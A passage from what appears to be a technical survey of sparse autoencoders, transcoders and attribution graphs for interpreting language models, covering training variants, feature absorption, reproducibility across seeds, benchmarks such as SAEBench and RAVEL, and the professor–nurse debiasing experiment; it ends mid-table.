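The basic penalty shrinks every code. Suppose a feature has strength s and only its own entry, f, is active. The loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a code that should be 1 comes out as 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 gets a code of 0.

**TopK** SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep the k largest codes for each token, setting the rest to zero. This lets the researcher choose the sparsity directly, and no penalty shrinks the codes that are kept. A drawback is that every token gets the same number of entries, however simple or complicated its meaning.

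**JumpReLU** SAEs let the number vary. Each entry has its own learned threshold θ, and a code keeps its full value above θ and becomes zero below it. When one of the five features on the circle is active at strength 1, its neighbours' readings are 0.31. An ordinary ReLU can set these to zero by subtracting 0.31 from every reading, but that lowers the active feature's code to 0.69. Larger encoder weights could restore the code to 1 at this strength, but they could not give the right value at every strength. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.4 sets the neighbours' codes to zero and leaves the active feature's code at 1.

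The JumpReLU penalty counts active entries instead of adding up their codes. Because the count changes only in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so training has to use an approximate one. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) penalise the squared distance between the count and a target, so that training settles near that target. They also penalise entries that are active too often. A strong enough penalty eliminated every entry active on more than 10 per cent of tokens.

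**Matryoshka** SAEs address a fault that sparsity itself encourages. Every pig is a mammal, so a text about pigs should activate an entry for "pig" and one for "mammal". The SAE can save a code by learning "pig" and "mammals other than pigs" instead, a fault known as absorption. A Matryoshka SAE consists of nested dictionaries, such as the first 1,000 entries, the first 4,000 and all 16,000. Its loss adds up the reconstruction errors of each:

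L = ‖h − ĥ_1,000‖² + ‖h − ĥ_4,000‖² + ‖h − ĥ_16,000‖² + sparsity penalty

The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the model's activations on texts about pigs without using later entries. If it has an entry for "mammal" but none for "pig", the loss rises when "mammal" doesn't activate on those texts.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse than the others at reconstruction for a given sparsity, but with 40 to 200 active entries they did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption, and their lead grew with dictionary size. A researcher who compared the SAEs only on reconstruction would have rejected the ones that separated concepts best.

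### The dictionary for the three-number network

The three-number network produces only two hidden vectors, (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0). A dictionary entry along (1, 1, 0)/√2 reconstructs the first with a single code of √2, about 1.41. Separate entries for c and a need two codes of 1, which add up to 2. Codes can't be negative, so the second vector needs entries that point in the opposite direction, but the totals are the same.

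The penalty therefore favours the merged entry. Counting active entries also favours it, because one entry is active instead of two. A TopK SAE with k = 1 would learn the merged entry too, because an entry for c alone leaves a squared error of 1.

Setting the merged entry's code to zero reduces the output to 0, just as erasing that direction did. The entry therefore passes a causal test, but half of it is a coordinate that has no effect on the output. The SAE's training could not account for this, because its loss depends only on the hidden vectors and not on the formula y = c + 2d.

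Still, the dictionary avoids the worst mistake that distributed alignment search makes on this network. The direction (0, 1, 1)/√2 reverses the answer by moving d away from zero, but it is a poor dictionary entry because d is zero in every hidden vector. Using it would add an error along d unless another entry cancelled it.

More varied data would not necessarily separate c from a. Suppose the two coordinates were independent and always either −1 or +1. Four diagonal entries, one for each combination, would describe every hidden vector with a single code of 1.41, while separate entries would need codes totaling 2. Other researchers have found such spurious combinations in toy models, and McDougall and colleagues list them among the open problems for SAEs.

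Separate entries have a lower average penalty than diagonal ones if the coordinates are often zero. If each coordinate is non-zero with probability p, independently of the other, the average penalty is 2p for the separate entries and √2·p(2 − p) for the diagonal ones. The separate entries therefore have the lower penalty whenever p is below 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Real features are presumably much rarer than that, but rarity doesn't favor separate entries for two features that always occur together.

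### How to use a dictionary

1. **Choose a place.** An SAE usually covers one layer, and within it the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream. Patching whole layers first can narrow the choice.
2. **Choose the size and sparsity.** A larger dictionary reconstructs hidden vectors better but tends to split broad features into narrower ones. Earlier work found the most interpretable entries when between 20 and 200 were active per token. Karvonen and colleagues advise testing several sparsities, because many scores depend heavily on this choice.
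3. **Train the SAE or download one.** Training requires only unlabelled text, but a full set for a modern model is expensive.
4. **Find candidate entries** with one of the methods below.
5. **Read examples** of text on which each candidate is active.
6. **Intervene** on the candidates and measure how the output changes.

Researchers who study open models can often use SAEs that have already been trained. The first Gemma Scope release provided them for Google's Gemma 2 models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the "canonical" SAEs from that release, which have an L0 close to 100. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, although *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team had made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

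The new collection covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. The standard dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 entries, with target sparsities of 10 or 100. Four layers of each model also have residual-stream dictionaries with about a million entries. The free library SAELens loads many of these files.

The quickest way to find candidates is activation contrast. For a concept such as sentiment, the researcher computes

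contrast of entry i = (average fᵢ on positive texts) − (average fᵢ on negative texts)

and keeps the entries with the largest differences. A sparse probe goes a step further by training a linear classifier on the codes of only the top one, two or five entries. If a single entry predicts the concept well, the dictionary has isolated it. Both methods find where information is readable, so they share the weakness of ordinary probes.

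Researchers can instead train a mask to select entries by their effect. To change the country a model associates with Paris, they compute codes for "Paris" and "Tokyo" and train a mask of zeros and ones that marks which codes to copy from "Tokyo". With a good mask, the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that Parisians speak French. Training the mask requires examples with known answers, so this step gives up part of the advantage of working without labels.

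Reading examples can produce wrong labels. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied entries that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, uses for addition. They mislabelled one as "the sum ends in 5" when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They caught such mistakes by checking the entries on every possible sum, but nobody can check every relevant input for an entry that seems to represent refusal. Reading examples of weak activation also helps, because the strongest examples may all come from one narrow use.

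For the intervention, she should keep the part of the hidden vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If vᵢ is entry i and f′ᵢ its new code, then

h_new = h + Σ (f′ᵢ − fᵢ)vᵢ

If the codes don't change, this leaves h unchanged. Replacing h with the SAE's reconstruction would mix the effect of the intervention with that of the reconstruction error. Setting entries to zero tests the selection more strictly than amplifying them. Amplifying a few entries can change the output even when many others carry the same concept, but setting entries to zero removes the concept only if the researcher has found every entry that carries it.

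### Circuits made of dictionary entries

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, rank entries with attribution patching, treating every code as an activation. They also score the reconstruction errors, so the circuit shows how much of the behaviour passes through parts that the SAEs don't explain. They use integrated gradients with ten points for better accuracy.

They tested this on subject–verb agreement. In Pythia-70M, circuits of about 100 entries and error terms accounted for most of the model's preference for the right verb, and in Gemma 2 2B about 500 were enough. Circuits built from neurons needed roughly 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half of that preference.

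The comparison favors the dictionaries, because each error term is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the error terms. Removing them from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing them from the MLPs and attention did less damage. The researchers also excluded the first third of each circuit from the evaluation, since early entries often respond to specific words that don't appear in the test sentences.

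They examined two smaller circuits in detail, using sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees". Some entries detect whether the subject is plural, others detect the end of the clause about the teacher, and the last group promotes "have" over "has". The Pythia circuit had 86 parts and the Gemma circuit 223, and each accounted for only 21 per cent of the behaviour.

### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

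In the paper's most practical experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier could get every training example right by detecting gender, and it largely learned to do that instead of detecting profession.

A concept eraser couldn't have fixed this with the same labels, because gender and profession are perfectly correlated in the training examples. Marks and colleagues instead computed a circuit for the classifier and read its entries one by one. They judged 55 of the 67 entries in the Pythia circuit and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit to be irrelevant to profession, and set those entries to zero. This method, called SHIFT, relies on the SAEs having been trained on general text, where gender and profession aren't perfectly correlated.

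The table shows accuracy on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. Ideally, the classifier's output would match gender only 50 per cent of the time. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
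| Original | 62% | 87% | 24% | 68% | 82% | 18% |
| Random entries removed | 62% | 88% | 24% | 67% | 82% | 18% |
| Chosen entries removed | 89% | 54% | 76% | 76% | 52% | 50% |
| Chosen entries removed, then retrained | 93% | 52% | 89% | 95% | 52% | 93% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93% | 49% | 92% | 95% | 51% | 93% |

Although retraining used only the original biased biographies, the final classifiers were about as good as ones trained on balanced data. The random control rules out the possibility that removing any 55 entries would have helped. For Gemma, removing the entries also damaged the classifier. Before retraining, it did worse than another method that also needs no balanced labels and reached 90 per cent on profession.

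The success depends on a person recognising the unwanted cue, which is easy when an entry promotes words associated with women but may not be easy when the cue is unfamiliar. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that different people might label the same entry differently.

### Transcoders

SAEs describe hidden vectors but not the computation between them. If an entry before an MLP affects one after it, the effect passes through the MLP's non-linear neurons and so depends on whatever else is active. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP. It reads the MLP's input x and learns to predict its output through a few active entries:

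ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec, trained to minimise ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖²

A skip transcoder adds a term W_skip x, which captures the linear part of the MLP's computation without using dictionary entries. McDougall and colleagues found that this improved accuracy at a given sparsity.

In a cross-layer transcoder, an entry reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ is the sum of what all entries up to that layer write there:

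ŷ_ℓ = W_(1→ℓ) f₁ + W_(2→ℓ) f₂ + … + W_(ℓ→ℓ) f_ℓ

Without cross-layer entries, several layers that strengthen the same feature in turn would produce a chain of near-identical entries. Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step chain of Copenhagen entries, which the cross-layer version reduced to entries in the first layer. Shortening the chain carries a risk, because the replacement then has a different causal structure from the model. In ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark entries reinforced each other across layers, but the cross-layer version does not show this interaction.

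The number of parameters in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers. Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest of its five models, but it has ordinary transcoders for every layer of all five. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists other open transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B and for Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

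### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph uses transcoder entries to trace how a model arrived at one particular token. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and rescaling factors.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder and hold the recorded values fixed.
3. Add the transcoder's error at each layer and position, so that the output matches the model's exactly.
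4. Draw a node for every active entry, input token, error and likely output token.
5. For each pair of nodes, multiply the first node's activation by the weight of its direct effect on the second. This product is the edge between them.
6. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

With attention and rescaling fixed, the input to each entry is the sum of the edges leading to it, apart from constant terms. An entry with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a second entry contributes 2 to the second entry's input.

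Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million entries. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph has a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin. To check this, the researchers intervened on the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas entries, the Texas entries weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas entries and activated the California entries, it answered "Sacramento".

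A concept often has no single dictionary entry, so researchers group similar entries by hand. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no entry active on all twelve.

Anyone can now build such graphs for open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for computing them and a website, Neuronpedia, for exploring them.

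### What the graphs leave unexplained

Step 3 guarantees the right output, so a matching output is not evidence that the explanation is good. Without the added errors, the best transcoder for an 18-layer research model reproduced the model's top token on only 50 per cent of prompts. The test excluded the easiest prompts, those on which the model was more than 80 per cent confident. By a normalised measure, the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku missed about 22 per cent of the MLP output, compared with about 12 per cent for the 18-layer model.

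Two further scores measure how much of a graph runs through errors, which nobody can interpret. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that doesn't come from errors, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to errors. In an example that Ameisen and colleagues chose as representative, these scores were 0.80 and 0.61. The replacement score is lower because gaps accumulate along a path. If each of two steps is 80 per cent explained, the path is 64 per cent explained.

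Simplifying the graph loses more. In another example, the default setting left a graph of 55 nodes with a completeness score of 0.70, while one with 236 nodes scored 0.87. On unusual prompts, the errors can hide everything of interest. When the researchers disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and they couldn't trace why the model refused.

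The transcoder may also compute the right values in the wrong way. A transcoder trained to predict the three-number network's output, for instance, could read a instead of c. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared the graphs' predictions with the effects of interventions on the real model. The predicted influence of one entry on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

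Graphs of this kind also omit entries whose suppression matters, and they treat the attention patterns as fixed. When a model continues a repeated phrase, for example, the graph shows which earlier word it copied but not why it attended to that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added a way to explain attention patterns in terms of pairs of entries.

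Before that addition, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas prompt is one of those successes, but they say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

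## Testing whether dictionary features are real

An attribution graph can be no more reliable than the dictionary entries in it. An SAE is trained to reconstruct hidden vectors from few entries, but this doesn't ensure that another training run would find the same entries, that they reflect anything the network learned, or that each one stands for a single concept. Researchers have tested these assumptions separately and found exceptions to each.

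### Agreement between training runs

An SAE's weights start as random numbers set by a random seed. If the network has one true set of features, the seed shouldn't matter much. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to the seed, based on two seeds.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two SAEs with about 33,000 entries each on one MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. Dictionary entries have no fixed order, so they paired entries one-to-one across the two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder weights. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at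 least 0.7.

Two SAEs for Pythia shared only 42 per cent of their entries, and the figure was 30 per cent for a dictionary of 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B. The standard for a match was lenient, since two directions 45 degrees apart would pass. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of entries still appeared in only one.

Many of the unshared entries were easy to interpret, so a single dictionary misses meaningful features that another run would have found. One such entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Agreement also fell as dictionaries grew, which weakens the hope of listing all of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the hidden vectors rather than a list of the features the model actually uses.

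Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and calculated how often each entry reappeared in the others. They also compared kinds of SAE at similar sparsity:

| Kind of SAE | Active entries per token | Variance explained | Entries found in at least 95% of runs | Entries found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (ReLU) | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
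| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The basic SAE is the most reproducible, although newer designs beat it on reconstruction. For TopK, the share of entries that almost never reappear fell with more training but levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

These unstable entries contribute little. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing a set of stable entries with removing four times as many unstable ones, because unstable entries are active less often. Removing the unstable entries still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Automatic descriptions of unstable entries mentioned substrings 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones.

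But the unstable entries, as a group, span roughly the same subspace in every run, so they aren't pure noise. This could happen if several features share a few dimensions that each SAE divides up differently. To test this, the researchers generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in almost every run. In such a case, a researcher can trust the plane but not the individual entries. The simulation shows that this mechanism is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable entry in a language model.

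Stability across runs doesn't prove that an entry is right, either, because separate runs can learn the same wrong entry if they share the same bias. In the three-number network, every successful run would learn the same merged entry for c and a, although the network reads only c.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

If dictionary entries reflect what a network has learned, an untrained network should produce worse ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights.

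A language model scored the dictionary entries automatically. In one prompt, the model describes an entry from examples of text that activates it. In another, it receives that description and new examples with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the entry. The description is considered good if the model judges correctly.

For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred, so the method doesn't give everything a high score. In smaller models, the trained network scored higher, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that the scores distinguish trained from random one-layer models.

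A random network can produce interpretable entries because its input is already structured. The word "cat" always enters as the same vector, and random layers can preserve enough of the difference between words for an SAE to learn an entry for "cat". Such an entry is easy to describe, so it scores well. In trained networks, however, entries in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, while those in random networks still responded to only one or a few.

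Reproducibility distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than automatic descriptions do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of reproducible dictionary entries fell sharply, but automatic descriptions could still score highly. An entry that is both reproducible and easy to describe is therefore better evidence of learning than one that is only easy to describe.

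### Random dictionaries for trained networks

The reverse control keeps the trained network and randomises the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some weights restricted. One version had a frozen decoder, so its dictionary entries stayed random directions throughout training. Another had a frozen encoder, so random weights determined which inputs activated each entry most strongly. In a "soft-frozen" version, entries could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

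These results are for BatchTopK, a version of TopK that sets the number of active entries per batch of tokens instead of per token. Probing means predicting a concept from one entry, and editing means changing one fact about an entity without changing others.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
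| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single restricted dictionary tested by Korznikov and colleagues came close to the fully trained SAE on every measure. They report that these baselines "match" trained SAEs, citing 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, but the 0.69 and 0.73 come from different dictionaries. Across all their models and layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and 30 of 30 on variance explained.

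The soft-frozen dictionary is also less random than it sounds. An entry with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can move every entry a long way towards a real feature. The frozen decoder is a cleaner control for editing, and it did clearly worse. For probing, the frozen encoder is cleaner, because a probe reads the codes the encoder produces. The frozen encoder scored 0.64, about the same as the 0.65 Karvonen and colleagues got by probing the model's own coordinates.

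The criticism of the benchmarks still stands. A score of 0.72 is well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, but much closer to the 0.64 from random encoder weights. Soft-frozen entries also scored 0.88 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The trained dictionary's score alone doesn't show how much of it comes from training and how much from having tens of thousands of entries to choose from.

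### Splitting and absorption

An entry can be reproducible and learned but still not match one concept. In feature splitting, a concept with one entry in a small dictionary has several in a larger one, so "mathematics" may become "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one entry for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lower-case l.

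To detect splits, researchers train a probe on the best entry for a concept and then add more entries. *Tree SAE* (2026), which tries to build hierarchies of concepts into the dictionary, uses the same test and counts a split if an extra entry raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected. Splitting is usually manageable because each part still has a clear meaning.

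Absorption is harder to notice. One entry in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary appears to mean "starts with S". It is active on most tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on "short". The model can still spell "short", and a linear probe on the hidden vector detects the S.

The information was in a different entry, for the word "short". That entry's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main entry's. But the entry is about five times as active on "short" as the main entry is on other words, so it contributes about as much of the S direction as the main entry does on those words. When Chanin and colleagues set the "short" entry to zero, the model became much less likely to name the right first letter. When they removed the S direction from the entry before repeating the test, the effect disappeared.

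This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose S and T are perpendicular unit vectors, where S represents "starts with S" and T represents the word "short". The hidden vector for "short" is then S + T.

| Dictionary | Codes on "short" | Active entries | Total of the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate entries for S and T | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Entries for S and for (S + T)/√2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

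Both dictionaries rebuild the vector exactly, so the one with absorption has the lower loss. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four features in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four features when they were independent, but absorption appeared when one could occur only together with another. Absorption therefore doesn't require superposition or non-linear features.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity at most reduced absorption and did not eliminate it. This matters most for monitoring, because an entry for deception might look reliable on a researcher's examples but fail to activate on a particular kind of deception that has its own entry.

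An entry can be narrower than its label for other reasons. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found an entry that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (AUROC 0.99). After they translated the texts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the entry didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

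Even a good dictionary leaves part of each hidden vector unexplained. The fully trained Gemma dictionary, for example, missed 15 per cent of the variance. How much this matters depends on how much the network's output relies on the missing part. In the three-number network, a dictionary that reproduces only a or only c explains half of the variance, but the output stays the same with only c and falls to 0 with only a.

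Measuring the model's loss with the reconstruction in place of the original activations counts only errors that affect predictions. But the average loss barely reflects rare failures. Suppose a concept occurs once in 10,000 tokens, and leaving it out of the reconstruction raises the loss on those tokens by 5, a very large amount. The average loss then rises by only 0.0005, too little to notice.

Dictionaries tend to miss rare features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial hidden vectors from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the right size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four kinds of SAE explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered between 7 and 9 per cent. Almost all the recovered features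 were among the most common.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while the other three recovered almost none yet still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. Variance explained is therefore a poor guide to whether a dictionary contains the right features.

This test is harder than the real problem in one respect, because its features interfere with each other more. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, interference alone gives an inactive feature a reading with a magnitude of about 0.45, almost half that of an active one. For 160 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the figure is about 0.26. The recovery rates may therefore be too low for real models, though the simulation also omits the correlations between features that cause absorption.

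### SAEBench

SAEBench, the benchmark that Karvonen and colleagues built, scores an SAE in eight ways because no single score captures what makes a dictionary useful.

| Measure | What the test does |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replaces the hidden vector with the reconstruction and measures the model's loss |
| Automated interpretability | Tests whether a description of an entry predicts which texts activate it |
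| Sparse probing | Predicts a labelled concept from one, two or five entries |
| Absorption | Looks for words on which the entry for a first letter is silent and others carry the letter |
| Unlearning | Suppresses entries for biology and checks that the model forgets hazardous biology but little else |
| Spurious correlation removal | Sets entries for an unwanted cue, such as gender, to zero in a biased classifier |
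| Targeted probe perturbation | Sets the entries for one class to zero and checks that only that class's probe gets worse |
| RAVEL | Changes one attribute of an entity and checks that the others stay the same |

Most papers that propose a new kind of SAE report mainly how well it reconstructs hidden vectors at a given sparsity. This score can improve while the features get worse, as in the "short" example, where the dictionary with absorption would score better.

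Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption but ranked fifth of seven on loss recovered when fewer than 100 entries were active. Enlarging dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability. But it made absorption worse for every kind of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka.

The best sparsity also depends on the measure. Dictionaries with fewer active entries are often easier to interpret, but scores on targeted probe perturbation and RAVEL were highest with more than 400 active entries. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise and advise against combining the measures into one number. Their results also depend on the model, since Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage at removing spurious correlations in Gemma 2 2B but not in Pythia-160M.

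### Whether dictionaries help in practice

Another way to test a dictionary is to see whether it helps with a task people already care about. Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing and collected 113 datasets for tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They expected SAEs to help most when labels are scarce, because a probe that chooses among a few meaningful entries should need fewer examples than one that learns a direction from scratch.

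One study compared a hypothetical researcher who could use five standard kinds of probe with one who could also use SAE probes. For each dataset, each researcher picked the method that did best on validation data, and only then looked at the test score. This prevents SAEs from appearing useful just because there are many of them to try.

With plenty of data, the second researcher picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on average. SAEs also didn't help on average with as few as two training examples, or when one class was much rarer. Two other tests compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe showed no advantage when up to half of the labels were corrupted, and it often did worse on a different kind of text from the training data.

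An earlier Anthropic study by Bricken and colleagues, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may explain it. When their SAE probes used only the last token of a text, they beat ordinary probes on 2.2 per cent of datasets. Using each dictionary entry's highest value anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6 per cent, but it fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to use.

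Google DeepMind's interpretability team also became less optimistic about SAEs. In March 2025 it published a report titled *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, though it still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

These results are better evidence about whether the entries are useful than about whether they are real. An ordinary probe can use any direction, including the right one, so even a perfect dictionary might help only a little. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test on small models whose true features are known.

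### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Peng and colleagues (2025) reply that dictionaries are for discovering unknown concepts, not for detecting known ones. On this view, the probing results are unsurprising, because a probe is the better tool once a concept has labels, though it can't find concepts that nobody has labelled.

Two of Kantamneni and colleagues' own datasets illustrate the reply. One contains sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. A single dictionary entry seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels were in fact ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25 per cent of the labels. On those examples, the single entry was more accurate than logistic regression or a probe with 128 entries, perhaps because it hadn't learned from the faulty labels.

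The other dataset contains texts by people and by ChatGPT. An entry that responds mainly to punctuation distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.82. The researchers then noticed that ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts with a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about the writing.

They could have found both problems without an SAE. Logistic regression's predictions conflicted with the grammar labels on similar sentences. When they ran their classifier for ChatGPT's writing on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. They still see some advantage in dictionaries, which can show several cues separately, while a single classifier combines them into one direction. The biased classifier of professors and nurses is a stronger case for the reply, because reading the dictionary entries made it possible to separate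 two concepts that the labels could not separate.

The reply is plausible, but it makes dictionaries harder to evaluate, because nobody has a list of the concepts a search should have found. Random networks also yield dictionary entries with convincing descriptions, so researchers need to confirm a discovery with an intervention or fresh data.

### Attempts at repair

Some repairs don't need labels for training. To reduce the dependence on the seed, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and used the most reproducible ones to start a new SAE. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable entries. This method requires training several SAEs to get one. It also can't remove a fault that all the runs share, and absorption may be such a fault.

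Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, use labels instead. They first train an SAE in the usual way, then continue training with one entry reserved for each concept on a fixed list. The new loss is

L = L_SAE + λ₁·L_concept + λ₂·L_overlap + λ₃·L_answer

L_SAE is the usual sparse autoencoder loss. L_concept is high if the wrong reserved entry is most active, and L_overlap penalises correlation between the reserved entries and the rest. L_answer is the error of a small classifier that predicts the answer to a question from the reserved entries alone. The thousands of other entries can represent everything else.

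The AlignSAE paper tested the method on GPT-2 with six concepts, such as a person's birth city or university, and questions about invented people. Changing which reserved entry was active switched the model's answer to the intended fact in 94.8 per cent of cases. On questions that combine two relations, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", swaps succeeded four times as often as with an ordinary SAE. The paper also reports that AlignSAE separates concepts between nine and infinitely many times better than ordinary SAEs. The upper figure is infinite because the ordinary SAE scored zero, so it gives little information about the size of the improvement.

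Labels make the reserved entries easy to find, but the researcher has to know the concepts in advance and label examples of each. Only the free entries can reveal something unexpected, and they have the same problems as before. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the match between concepts and entries comes from the supervised training and doesn't necessarily reflect how the model organises the information.

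In the three-number network, entries reserved for z = +1 and z = −1 could read their values from a, the copy that the network never uses. If each entry's direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2 or its opposite, swapping the two codes changes c as well as a and reverses the output. The entries would have the right labels and always pass the swap test, even though they read the wrong coordinate.

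## The methods tested on the same tasks

A researcher can swap a learned subspace, a few dictionary entries or a handful of neurons between two runs and check the output. Several benchmarks use such swaps to compare families of methods on the same task. Methods trained on the effect of swaps usually score highest, but the size of their lead depends on the variable, the scoring and the labels each method had.

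### Changing one fact about Paris

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares methods by how well they change one attribute of an entity without affecting the others. The benchmark covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each.

RAVEL's score is the average of two parts:

- **Cause:** the share of swaps that change the intended attribute to the source's value, for instance by placing Paris in Japan.
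- **Isolation:** the share of swaps that leave another attribute, such as the language people speak in Paris, at the base's value, averaged over the other attributes.

Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, swapped only at the last token of the entity's name, and reported results for the best layer. "Principal components" in the table are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the hidden vectors vary along them.

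| Method | How it chose what to swap | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | effect of swaps on all attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |
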